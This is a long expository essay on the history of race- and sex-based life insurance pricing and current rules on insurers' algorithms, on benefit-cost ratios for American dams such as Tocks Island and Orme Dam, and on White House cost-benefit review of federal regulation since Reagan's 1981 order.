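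In 1894 Metropolitan returned to equal premiums but required every Black applicant to have a full medical examination. In 1907 it introduced separate "substandard" plans. It paid agents no commission on standard policies sold to Black customers, so agents had no reason to offer them, even though the price was equal. New York outlawed unequal commissions in 1935, and Metropolitan stopped soliciting Black customers there. Three years later a policyholder in Brooklyn complained that his local representative would not sell him more insurance. The company explained that the staff who now collected premiums in Black districts could not sell life insurance "to any one, regardless of color", but that he could apply at a district office.

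John Hancock, the third large industrial insurer, apparently never had two price lists. An expert witness the company later hired found that it had not sought Black customers or paid commissions on their policies until about 1953. The company sold roughly 70 million industrial policies up to 1967. Black customers bought about 550,000 of them, mostly after 1953.

These practices were hard to challenge because each had an explanation that did not mention race. Thurgood Marshall, then the leading lawyer of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, could not get car insurance in 1940. The company told him this was because his neighbourhood, Harlem, was "congested". He thought such refusals were becoming more common, but that building a court case from them was practically impossible.

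### What ended explicit race rates

Metropolitan dropped its substandard industrial plans in 1948 and began equalising future death benefits on existing policies. In the early 1960s actuaries and state regulators produced a single industrial mortality table for customers of all races. They built it from the deaths of white policyholders at eighteen companies and added margins, partly to allow for the racial mix of each company's customers.

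Racial classification still predicted deaths when insurers abandoned it. A study published in 1939 put Black mortality in industrial insurance 83 per cent above white mortality on average. Heen argues that a change in beliefs was decisive. Hoffman had given race-based prices a biological justification, which scientists publicly rejected from 1938 onwards, most prominently in a UNESCO declaration of 1950. If bad housing, poverty and segregation caused the early deaths, insurers could no longer present the difference as natural. Most large companies had changed their prices for new customers before Congress passed the major civil rights laws of the 1960s.

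Heen argues persuasively that the state laws mostly changed the form of discrimination. The evidence that beliefs were the main cause is weaker, because it consists largely of timing and other things happened at the same time. A trade union campaigned against Metropolitan's practices in 1947, the year before the company gave way. Heen also notes that both Black and white policyholders were living longer, so Metropolitan could equalise rates while reducing them for everyone. Rising wages meant that more Black customers could afford larger policies, and white companies would soon compete for them.

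The companies' later conduct is also evidence that they did not simply change their minds. Metropolitan kept paying some unequal commissions until about 1958, and until at least the mid-1960s it recorded applicants' race and set different policy limits and examination rules for Black applicants. In a 1988 survey, 22 insurers said they were still collecting race-based premiums on old policies. In 2000, American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders, some of whom had been paying up to a third more than white customers until that year. New beliefs probably made the open price difference indefensible, while pressure and falling death rates determined when companies gave it up.

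The one clear victory in court was against a public insurer. Wisconsin's state life fund rejected James Rancher, a student who worked in a shoe repair shop, because it treated all non-white applicants as substandard. Its commissioner relied on figures showing that insured Black people died at about 150 per cent of the white rate, and said he had no power to charge more than the standard premium. In 1953 the state's supreme court ruled against the commissioner, reasoning that some Black applicants, properly screened, would live as long as white ones. The court interpreted only the law governing the fund, so private companies could continue as before.

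### Sex

The industrial insurers ignored another large difference in their own records, the one between men's and women's death rates. Between 1911 and 1916, white men aged 35 to 44 with Metropolitan policies died at a rate more than 72 per cent above that of white women. Black men of that age died at a rate 20 per cent above that of white men. The racial gap was much larger at younger ages, so the actuaries did not invent it. Yet Metropolitan classed Black people as substandard and white men as the norm, and offered women no discount, so the death rates alone cannot explain its choice of categories.

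Sex-based prices later became standard in ordinary life insurance and annuities. Because women live longer, they pay less for life cover but receive less each month from an annuity. For the same reason, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute 14.84 per cent more to its pension scheme than men. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but ruled against the department, because federal employment law protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court applied the rule to benefits. Arizona had let its employees save with outside insurers under a plan that would have paid Nathalie Norris about $320 a month, compared with about $354 for a man with the same savings.

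Both rulings bound only employers, so someone who buys life insurance or an annuity privately in the United States can still expect a price that depends on sex. Bills in Congress to ban the practice in all insurance failed in the early 1980s, probably partly because women, whom the ban was meant to help, would have gained on annuities but paid more for life insurance. Congress did go further in health insurance, where it ruled out pricing by sex. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* notes that the Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums by only five factors, such as age, location and tobacco use.

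The European Union has gone further. A 2004 directive banned sex-based premiums but let governments permit them where accurate data supported the difference. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down for new contracts from 21 December 2012. Without disputing the data, the judges objected that the exception had no time limit and so could defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment indefinitely.

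### Actuarial fairness

Tarbox's defence of Prudential is now called actuarial fairness. It holds that a premium is fair when it matches the expected claims of the customer's group. To justify a classification, an insurer must show that a characteristic is statistically connected to the number or cost of claims, but need not explain why. The principle has some moral appeal, because if two groups with different risks pay the same price, the lower-risk group pays part of the other's costs without having agreed to. Metropolitan's official historian wrote that equal rates for Black customers "would have been discrimination against the whites".

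In both *Manhart* and Rancher's case, the courts relied on the fact that many people differ from their group's average. That objection applies equally to weight, pulse and age, and insurers could not set prices without averages. A more serious objection is that a group's average may result from how others have treated the group. Wiggins describes Prudential's figures as "history without history". Suppose a city confines Black families to crowded housing and its hospitals turn them away. More of them die young, the insurer records this accurately, and it charges the survivors more for burial insurance. The survivors then pay for an injury that others did to them, and have less money to escape it.

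Insurers reply that they did not build the slums and that a company that ignores risk will fail. Their main argument is adverse selection, the tendency of people at high risk to buy more insurance than others when everyone pays the same price. If two groups of 1,000 people have expected deaths of 5 and 10, and everyone buys the same amount of cover at one price, that cover costs $7.50 per $1,000. If a rival offers the safer group $5, many people in that group leave, and the first insurer must raise its price towards $10 or lose money.

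The adverse selection argument is strong when one company acts alone. It is weaker against a law that binds every company, because no rival can then offer a lower price, although people can still buy more or less cover in response. Insurers also seem to have exaggerated the danger. For decades they sold industrial policies at one price to men and women with very different death rates. According to the record in Rancher's case, several insurers ignored race, including Mutual Life of New York and the federal scheme for soldiers. Adverse selection is therefore a reason to estimate what a particular ban would cost and to apply the ban to the whole market, but it doesn't determine who ought to bear the costs of past injustice.

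### Rules for algorithms and outside data

Many life insurers now approve some applicants within days and without a medical examination. Their models use prescription records, driving records and sometimes credit data. None of these models needs an applicant's race as an input, but an address or a credit history can carry much of the same information, as Marshall's neighbourhood did.

In 2021 Colorado passed Senate Bill 21-169, the most far-reaching American law on the subject. It forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. The law treats discrimination as unfair when the data are correlated with a protected group, the group does disproportionately badly, and the harm is greater than the data's reasonable connection to the insurer's losses and costs can explain. Insurers may therefore still use data that put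 a protected group at a disadvantage if the data predict claims well enough, which preserves much of actuarial fairness. A state regulation has required life insurers to document and oversee their models since 2023, and Colorado extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

New York's financial regulator issued guidance to all insurers in July 2024, in Circular Letter No. 7. Under the guidance, an insurer should check whether a model disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, the insurer has to look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. The insurer cannot excuse itself by saying that an outside vendor keeps the model secret. It has to be ready to justify following the model's number, whereas under the points system insurers had to defend only departures from the number.

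About half the states have adopted a milder model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners approved in December 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme to govern their AI systems and must still follow existing laws on unfair discrimination, but no particular statistical test is required. Testing for racial discrimination is difficult because life insurers no longer ask applicants for their race. In 2023 Colorado's regulators drafted a rule under which insurers would estimate race from each customer's name and address, then compare approvals and prices between the estimated groups.

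## Cost-benefit analysis of American dams and rivers

An agency that builds a dam can rarely test its forecasts the way insurers could eventually test their mortality tables, by comparing them with actual deaths. A dam's benefits arrive over fifty or a hundred years, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the valley without it. American engineers nevertheless came to justify dams with a single number, the ratio of benefits to costs, and their rivals soon learned to attack it.

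### How the ratio works

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a project's benefits divided by that of its costs. A project passes if the ratio is above 1. Analysts use present value because most people would rather have a dollar now than a dollar later. Discounting reduces the value of a future dollar by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 3 per cent, a dollar due next year counts as 97 cents today, and a dollar due in fifty years counts as 23 cents.

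Suppose a dam costs $100 million now and yields $5 million at the end of each year for 50 years. The benefits add up to $250 million before discounting. At 3 per cent, their present value is

5 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁵⁰) ÷ 0.03 = 128.6

or $128.6 million, so the ratio is 1.29. At 6 per cent the same benefits are worth only $78.8 million and the ratio is 0.79. The dam passes at any rate below about 4.4 per cent and fails at any rate above it.

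Economists have never agreed on the right discount rate. In the 1970s, Bradford and Feiveson pointed out in *Benefits and Costs, Winners and Losers* that savings accounts paid about 6 per cent while shoppers paid 15 or 20 per cent on instalment loans, and that people not yet born could not borrow or lend at any rate. Although conservationists usually care more than most people about the distant future, they argued for high rates because high rates made dams harder to justify.

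The ratio also depends on whether analysts count an item as a benefit or as a reduction in costs. A project with benefits of $150 million and costs of $100 million has a ratio of 1.5. If $30 million of the benefits consists of work for people who would otherwise be unemployed, an analyst could subtract it from the costs instead. The ratio then becomes 120 ÷ 70, or about 1.7, although the net gain is $50 million either way. Federal rules prevented this by making agencies count such work as a benefit.

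### From the Corps' word to a legal test

The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds the federal government's river works, calculated costs and benefits long before any law required it to. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually trusted its figures early in the twentieth century, so it had little need to standardise its methods.

In 1927 the Mississippi burst its levees in 145 places and killed 246 people. That year Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to study every major river basin in the country. Federal spending on rivers grew, and so did the demand to account for it. The National Research Council's *Assessing Benefits and Costs of Corps Projects* (2004) describes how the Corps did some counting of costs and benefits in its basin studies to discipline its growing programme.

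The Flood Control Act of 1936 made this practice a legal condition. The federal government could take part in a flood-control project if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. Porter called the Act one of the heroic attempts by Congress "to control its own bad habits", by which he meant handing out public works as favours. But the wording let an agency count gains to anyone, anywhere, and left open how to measure them.

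The agencies used this freedom. Lohmann (1997) reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* that in the 1940s the Corps declared three projects justified even though their benefit-cost ratios were between 0.53 and 0.82, citing considerations such as the welfare of the communities. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to reconsider a Maryland dam it had rejected with a ratio of 0.37. Within days the Corps had added figures for water supply, cleaner water and power downstream, which raised the ratio to 1.5.

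The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that brought irrigation to the West, was bolder in counting benefits. It credited one dam with the wheat that farmers would grow, the bread that bakers might make from it, and extra visits to local cinemas. Local supporters of another reservoir calculated how many seagulls would live on it, how many grasshoppers the gulls would eat, and how much the grain saved would be worth. They had a financial reason to be inventive, because farmers had to repay the cost of irrigation, while federal taxpayers paid for the share of a project that provided "intangible" benefits.

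From about 1940 the Corps faced opponents who had the resources to check its calculations. Railway companies stood to lose freight to barges on improved rivers, and electricity companies feared competition from public hydropower. Congressional hearings gave both a chance to probe the Corps' numbers. Porter thinks the decisive attacks came from inside the government, where the Corps was fighting the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation.

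### Two agencies on the Kings River

In 1940 the Corps and the Bureau each sent Congress a plan for a dam at Pine Flat, on the Kings River in California. The dams were similar, but the Corps valued the irrigation benefits at $995,000 a year and the Bureau at $1,255,000, about a quarter more. Both expected flood control to be worth roughly as much as irrigation. These figures come from *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* (1976), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a dispute arising from the dam.

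The balance between flood control and irrigation benefits mattered because President Roosevelt wanted the "dominant interest" in a project to determine who built it. The Corps would build dams that were mainly for flood control, and the Bureau would build those mainly for irrigation. Roosevelt judged that Pine Flat was mainly for irrigation, but local landowners insisted that it was mainly for flood control.

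The water users cared about the question mainly because of the Bureau's acreage limit. Under the laws governing the Bureau, an owner could receive project water for no more than 160 acres unless he agreed to sell the rest of his land at a price that excluded any value the dam had added. In the Tulare Lake Basin, which the river supplied, holdings above the limit averaged 2,600 acres, and one company's tract exceeded 60,000. The water users told Congress that they would rather have no dam than one built by the Bureau.

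The Bureau's commissioner did not think the figures should settle the matter either. He told a House committee that the government had gone into irrigation to develop the country and not to make money, so comparing dollar amounts could not show which purpose was dominant. In 1944 Congress gave the dam to the Corps but applied the acreage limit to its irrigation water, and the landowners spent the next three decades trying to escape it.

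By 1948 the Corps had revised its estimates to $3,382,000 a year for irrigation and $2,126,000 for flood control. Inflation presumably explains some of the increase. Still, by its own figures the Corps was now building an irrigation dam, a job that Roosevelt's rule assigned to its rival. The older estimates continued to have influence after the revision. In *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California exempted the landowners from the limit, giving as one reason that studies had shown flood control to be worth more than irrigation. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 1976.

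This quarrel was about who should own California's farmland, so calculation did not cause it and could not have ended it. But the quarrel did damage the reputation of the calculations. Theodore Schad, a water-policy official interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, recalled that the Pine Flat fight made people think all such projects were "just pork barrel stuff".

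### Uniform rules and the arrival of economists

The agencies tried to settle their disputes by agreeing on a common method. After four years of work, a committee representing them produced a report in 1950 known as the Green Book. It recommended that agencies value whatever a project used up at its market price. Critics replied that 1950 prices were a poor guide to what land or timber would be worth over the next hundred years. The alternative was to guess future values, and the economist R. J. Hammond called the resulting data "imaginary".

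The agencies behind the Green Book had equal standing, so they could only propose its standards to one another. In 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending requests on the president's behalf, issued its own standards as Circular A-47. More rules followed in 1962, 1973 and 1983. Each set addressed some objections to the previous one but introduced new assumptions that opponents could dispute.

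In 1949 reformers proposed a "Board of Impartial Analysis", which would have had people review projects by judgment instead of by a list of rules. The Corps and Congress rejected it. A board with its own judgment could have refused projects that Congress wanted, whereas Congress could adjust the terms of a formula. In 1955 a commission on government reform advised agencies to stop putting prices on intangible benefits, but that effort also failed.

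The Corps hired more economists during the 1950s, and they supplied a theory for what engineers had been doing by custom. Ideally, an analyst would ask everyone affected for the most they would pay to have the project, or the least they would accept to put up with it. Suppose boaters would pay $12 million for a lake and hikers would accept $8 million for the loss of a river. The project passes with a net benefit of $4 million, because the boaters could compensate the hikers and still be better off.

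The test does not require anyone to pay the hikers, however, and Bradford and Feiveson thought it had little moral force when compensation remained hypothetical. Its defenders could answer that if a government applies the test to hundreds of projects, most people will gain more than they lose over a lifetime. Bradford and Feiveson allowed that this might be true and asked for a version of this argument that somebody could check.

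The order of events supports Porter's thesis that institutions turn to rules under pressure from outsiders. The Corps had calculated costs and benefits in its own way for decades, and the agencies adopted a shared method, and then economic principles, only after powerful rivals had attacked the numbers. The wish to save labour explains little of this change, because dams were few and each one received years of study.

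### What decided the Tocks Island ratio

In 1962 Congress authorised the Corps to dam the Delaware River at Tocks Island and create a 37-mile lake between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Corps sent Congress an updated benefit-cost ratio every year but did not publish the assumptions behind it until 1974. Bradford and Feiveson could then repeat the calculation.

The Corps converted all costs and benefits into average yearly amounts, much as a mortgage turns the price of a house into equal payments. At a discount rate of 3⅛ per cent over 100 years, $400 million of construction came to $13.1 million a year. Running costs and later expansion raised the total to $18.3 million. The Corps counted yearly benefits of $29.0 million, which gave a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. These benefits were $11.7 million for recreation, $10.2 million for water supply, $3.8 million for flood control and $3.2 million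 for electricity.

Floods were a major reason for the project, but flood control made up only 13 per cent of the benefits. The Corps counted the property damage the dam would prevent but not the lives it might save. Without recreation, the benefits would have been less than the total cost, although a dam without beaches would also have cost somewhat less.

The table shows how the ratio changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The results for the discount rate and the number of visits are Bradford and Feiveson's, and the other two follow from their figures.

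| Assumption | Who chose it | Alternative | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 3⅛% | Congress | 5⅝%, the rate for newly authorised projects | 1.1 |
| $1.35 for each day's visit | Congress and several agencies | $0.75 or $2.25, the range for ordinary recreation in the 1973 rules | 1.3 or 2.0 |
| Visits growing from 4 million to 10 million a year | The Corps and the National Park Service | 4 million throughout | 1.4 |
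| 4½% interest on the reservoir used to value the water | The Corps, which had no authority to build a dam for water alone | 3⅛%, as for Tocks Island | 1.4 |

None of these changes alone brings the ratio below 1, but a rate of 5⅝ per cent combined with 4 million visits a year lowers it to about 0.9. The 5⅝ per cent was the government's current rate, which did not apply to Tocks Island because Congress had authorised the project earlier. The 4 million was a limit that New Jersey's governor had demanded. The Corps kept the higher visitor estimate because it expected the public to insist on more beaches once the first ones opened.

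The value of a visit was a compromise between the agencies and Congress, high enough to matter but low enough not to make the whole exercise look silly. The first director of the recreation area thought it could as easily have been ten times higher, since "it's all make believe". The water figure was also odd, because it was the cost of another reservoir rather than what anyone would pay for the water. It was based on the assumption that somebody would otherwise build that reservoir.

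The choice of what to leave out mattered as much as the prices. A lake would have needed new sewage works, and its visitors new roads. *Failures of Discourse* (Socolow 1976) estimates that these would have cost about as much as the dam itself. Adding another $400 million at 3⅛ per cent would have lowered the benefit-cost ratio to about 0.9. Socolow also reports that officials rejected a rival plan to enlarge an existing reservoir and fill it from the river in wet months. They dismissed it without analysis because it was "not a multipurpose project", although zoning could have kept new buildings off the flood plain.

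In 1969, a new estimate of recreation helped raise the dam's yearly benefits from $14.4 million to $22.9 million. A suspicious senator asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to investigate. Only additional visits count as a benefit of a dam, and the Corps estimated that the area already had 183,000 visitors a year, while the auditors estimated 1.2 million. The auditors also objected that the Corps counted enjoyment of the hills as a benefit of the dam, though people could enjoy them without a lake. The Senate did nothing, and the Corps essentially ignored the findings.

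Meanwhile, the government was buying land in the valley for a dam that the Corps never built. The project was set to displace about 20,000 people, whose losses appeared in the accounts mainly as part of a $93.5 million entry for "lands and damages". Charlie Garriss, whose parents had to leave, remembered a spring house over a spring that had never run dry, and said it "was worth a million dollars".

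### The land the Yavapai would not sell

Some owners at Tocks Island refused to name any reasonable price and still lost their homes. The Yavapai of the Fort McDowell reservation in Arizona did better. The Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, and Congress authorised it in 1968. The reservoir would have covered roughly half of the reservation, along with archaeological sites and the habitat of endangered species.

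In *The Struggle for Water*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland found the Bureau divided. Its older engineers were committed to the dam, while younger staff were committed to "rational choice", a procedure for comparing alternatives by explicit criteria. That procedure included harm to the Yavapai as one consideration to weigh against others. The Yavapai did not accept that their land was something to trade, and in 1976 they voted by about two to one against selling it.

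This kind of refusal causes problems for the theory as well as the agency. If some people would not accept any sum, their loss has no upper limit and the project cannot pass. Analysts usually avoid this result by supplying a number themselves. Lohmann reports that when British homeowners told a commission on a new London airport that no amount would compensate them, the commission recorded their demand as 200 per cent above the market price.

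The Yavapai's refusal could not legally block the dam, because the U.S. Code's *Orme Dam and Reservoir* provided for eminent domain, the government's power to take land against the owner's will in return for compensation. But unlike the owners on the Delaware, the Yavapai could refuse together. They held a referendum and campaigned for ten years. At Tocks Island, on the Delaware, officials bought out one household at a time, and each purchase weakened the services that the remaining neighbours relied on.

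Circumstances also helped the Yavapai. The threatened wildlife gave environmentalists their own reasons to oppose the dam, and the government had other ways to store water and control floods. In 1981 the Interior Department chose a different set of works, including a new dam on another river. The Yavapai's refusal kept money from ending the dispute in 1976, and the delay gave the other objections time to influence the decision. The refusal probably would not have stopped the dam if Phoenix had had no alternative. High Country News contrasts the Yavapai with the Gila River tribes, who nearly lost their livelihood because of upstream dams.

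The Yavapai would not exchange their land for cash, but they were willing to negotiate over water. In 1990 they agreed to a settlement with the federal government that gave them 36,000 acre-feet of water a year and a $13 million low-interest loan.

### Restraint or cover

The ratio did restrain Congress somewhat. Under the federal rules, Congress would not normally consider a project with a ratio below 1, and a member who disliked a colleague's favourite dam could send it to the Corps for analysis instead of voting against it. Engineers must also have dropped some poor projects early because they expected them to fail the test. Nobody can count those projects, so the record of famous disputes probably makes the ratio look like a weaker restraint than it was.

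The restraint fell mostly on the agencies. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, one speaker said that dollar figures for benefits such as saved lives are hard to produce and rarely convince anybody else. Anyone who thinks a project is better than its benefit-cost ratio therefore has to explain why in words, which the speaker also found hard. This transferred authority to the ratio, and went further than most economists wanted. In 1996 eleven prominent economists advised agencies to consider cost-benefit analyses, and to explain themselves when costs far exceed benefits, but said the results should not bind them. In 2004 the National Research Council found that the Corps still had to treat the ratio as a strict rule when it recommended projects.

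Congress kept its freedom to choose among projects. Bradford and Feiveson describe the benefit-cost ratio as a deliberately coarse filter that thinned out the proposals but left members plenty of options. Once a project's ratio was comfortably above 1, members paid little attention to how high it was. They still have a choice because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, demand for projects exceeds what the Corps can deliver with its recent funding.

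Congress mainly used the benefit-cost ratio to justify dams it wanted. It set the discount rate, let old projects keep a low one, pressed the Corps to reconsider the Maryland dam and ignored its own auditors on Tocks Island. The official ratio at Tocks Island was still 1.6 in the mid-1970s, when the project was losing political support. Opponents there and at Fort McDowell had persuaded enough people that the dams were a bad idea, so they did not need to win the argument about arithmetic.

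## Cost-benefit analysis of American regulation since 1981

Congress wrote the benefit-cost test for flood-control dams into a statute in 1936, but the test for most federal regulation came from the White House. On 17 February 1981, four weeks after taking office, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to compare costs and benefits before they regulated workplaces, cars, chemicals or almost anything else. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order.

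### What the two orders required

The order, whose text is in the Reagan Library, barred agencies from regulating "unless the potential benefits to society from the regulation outweigh the potential costs", except where a statute required something else. For each major rule, generally one with an effect of at least $100 million a year, the agency had to write a regulatory impact analysis. *Executive Order 12,291* (1985) lists the contents: the costs, the benefits, the net benefits, and any cheaper way of reaching the same goal, with the reasons for not choosing it.

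Earlier presidents had also asked for economic analysis. But according to a 1981 article in the Cato Institute's archive, Reagan wanted the cost-benefit test "applied and met", and nobody had explained how an agency could meet it when many benefits are hard to measure.

Agencies had to send their analyses to the president's budget office, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviewed them. Congress had created OIRA in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork. When an agency submits a draft rule today, OIRA's staff check the analysis, collect comments from other agencies and White House advisers, and ask for changes, then clear the draft or send it back. The agency publishes the cleared proposal, the public comments on it, and the final version goes through OIRA again. Each review normally takes up to 90 days. The president or vice president can settle a dispute.

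In a 1988 message to Congress, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 12291*, Reagan said his orders had made agencies "justify their exercise of regulatory discretion". In practice, agencies had to show that a new rule passed the cost-benefit test, but they usually didn't have to justify leaving a danger unregulated.

President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It kept OIRA and the comparison of costs and benefits, but it required benefits to "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, and it told agencies to consider effects they could not measure. Officials could therefore defend a rule whose measured benefits were lower than its costs if they explained what the figures left out. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, nonetheless thinks Clinton's order is closer to Reagan's than to Ford's or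 Carter's.

### Pricing a small risk of death

Most of the benefits that agencies have claimed for federal rules in recent decades come from preventing early deaths. To express these benefits in dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives the example of people who would each pay $10 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would pay $1 million in total and have one fewer death on average.

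Many estimates of the value of preventing a death come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year. Workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies that preventing one death is worth $10 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and union strength, so economists have to separate these influences statistically. They must also assume that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Surveys avoid that assumption by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, but few people are used to thinking about a risk of 1 in 100,000.

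Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 10 million people. It would save 100 statistical lives a year, worth $1 billion at $10 million each. Complying with it would cost $600 million.

| | Lives counted | Lives left out |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 statistical lives | $1,000 million | no entry |
| Cost of compliance | $600 million | $600 million |
| Net benefit | $400 million | −$600 million |

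The rule would save the same people in both columns. The estimate of 100 could be badly wrong without changing the result, because the rule passes if it saves more than 60 people. An analyst who deletes the line because the estimate is uncertain gets the same total as one who enters zero.

The official value of a life has been politically sensitive. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 per cent less than those of younger adults, after older Americans and their organisations protested.

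### How the courts divided

An executive order cannot override a statute, and both orders stated that they gave nobody a right to sue, so judges had to ask what each statute allowed. Four months after Reagan signed his order, the Supreme Court decided *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Textile companies wanted the government to weigh the cost of protecting workers from cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, against the benefits. The Court held that Congress had required protection "to the extent feasible", which meant whatever the industry was able to do. *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State* (Chen 2017) notes that the Court cited the 1936 flood-control law as an example of how Congress writes when it wants costs and benefits compared.

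In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, which must be "requisite to protect the public health" with a margin of safety. The EPA still calculated the costs for public use. When it tightened the standard for fine particles, or soot, in 2024, it defended the decision in the first paragraph of its press release by promising "as much as $77 in human health benefits" for every dollar spent.

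In other cases judges enforced the comparison of costs and benefits. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products under a statute that required it to use the "least burdensome" means of controlling unreasonable risks. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because the agency had not properly compared it with milder measures. The judges also thought parts of the ban cost far too much per life saved, and noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people than the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The EPA then largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under that law until Congress rewrote it in 2016.

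In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the EPA regulate toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had decided to regulate without considering the cost, which it later estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing mercury and similar pollutants that it could put a dollar value on came to only $4 million to $6 million a year, but the same equipment would also remove soot, which brought the total to at least $37 billion. The Court ruled that the EPA should have considered cost from the start. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be rational "to impose billions of dollars in economic costs" for a few dollars of benefit, but added that the law did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

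Chen records that Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of the test, welcomed this as a victory, while the legal scholar Amy Sinden read it as a rejection of compulsory quantification. Sinden's reading fits the wording better. Lower courts have sometimes required more of agencies. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on the election of company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had too little evidence of its benefits, although the executive orders did not bind the SEC at the time.

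### Sunstein and the critics

Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, argues in books such as *The Cost-Benefit State* (2002) that people judge risks badly. They demand action on vivid dangers while neglecting less striking ones that kill more people, and politicians respond to those demands. In his view, regulators can use estimates of harm to correct this and to identify rules that do damage elsewhere, for instance by driving manufacturers from one dangerous chemical to a worse one. He also thinks regulators cannot avoid valuing lives. An agency that rejects the $600 million rule above has treated 100 lives as worth less than $6 million each, even if it never writes the figure down.

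The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked this reasoning in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has, at least in theory, agreed to the risk, but a child who lives downwind of a power station has not. People also have convictions as citizens that their purchases do not reveal. In practice, Ackerman and Heinzerling add, engineers can usually price a filter, but many of the harms it prevents have no price and tend to be left out of the final comparison. They prefer laws that require the best available technology, or as much protection as an industry can achieve.

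Such laws still need a stopping point, since engineers can nearly always remove a little more pollution at a higher cost. For benefits that nobody can price, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, in which officials ask how large the missing benefit would have to be for the rule to pass the cost-benefit test. In the example, they would ask whether the rule is likely to save at least 60 people. This is a good solution as long as someone requires officials to do the analysis. The critics are right that a wage premium is not consent from people who never took the job, but their objection does not help an agency choose between two rules that cost the same and protect different numbers of people.

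### Whether analysis changes decisions

The standard example of a cost-benefit analysis that influenced policy is the EPA's study of lead in petrol. The Reagan administration had considered loosening the limits on lead, but in 1985 the EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent after its economists found that the health benefits would far exceed the cost. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that the government began removing lead in the 1970s, before anyone could have put a dollar value on most of those benefits.

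Cases like this are easier to find than a general effect. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in 2008 and found analyses that had improved particular rules, but little sign that regulation as a whole had improved. Researchers cannot observe the rules that agencies would have written without OIRA. Agencies may also write the analysis after choosing the rule. Chen's mathematical model of the review process suggests that an agency has less reason to be candid with the White House when their politics are further apart.

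The cost-benefit test has sometimes obstructed deregulation too. The Center for Progressive Reform concluded, with some surprise, that OIRA review had been a "formidable barrier" to hasty repeals during the first Trump administration. An agency that wants to repeal a rule has to account for the benefits the public will lose, and for air pollution rules these are often much larger than the savings. Some agencies responded by counting fewer benefits. When the EPA replaced a climate rule for power plants, it left the benefits to other countries out of its main estimates. When it reconsidered the mercury rule, it argued that reductions in soot should not count because they were a side effect.

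### Circular A-4, rewritten and restored

The White House budget office issues a document called Circular A-4 that explains how agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version recommended discounting future effects at 3 and 7 per cent. In November 2023 the Biden administration lowered the standard rate to 2 per cent. A benefit thirty years away counts for about four times as much at 2 per cent as at 7 per cent. The new version also let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer people and made it easier to count effects abroad.

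Susan Dudley, who had run OIRA under President George W. Bush, accepted some of the updates. But in *Safeguarding Objective and Evidence-Based Principles for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (GW Regulatory Studies Podcast, 2023), she objected that parts of the draft seemed designed to steer results towards the administration's policies. There were reasonable economic arguments for a lower discount rate, since interest rates had fallen. Still, several of the changes would make climate and health rules easier to pass, and when an administration adjusts the method in its own favour, the next one can more easily attack it.

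The new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version (GovInfo, 2025). The office did so in February.

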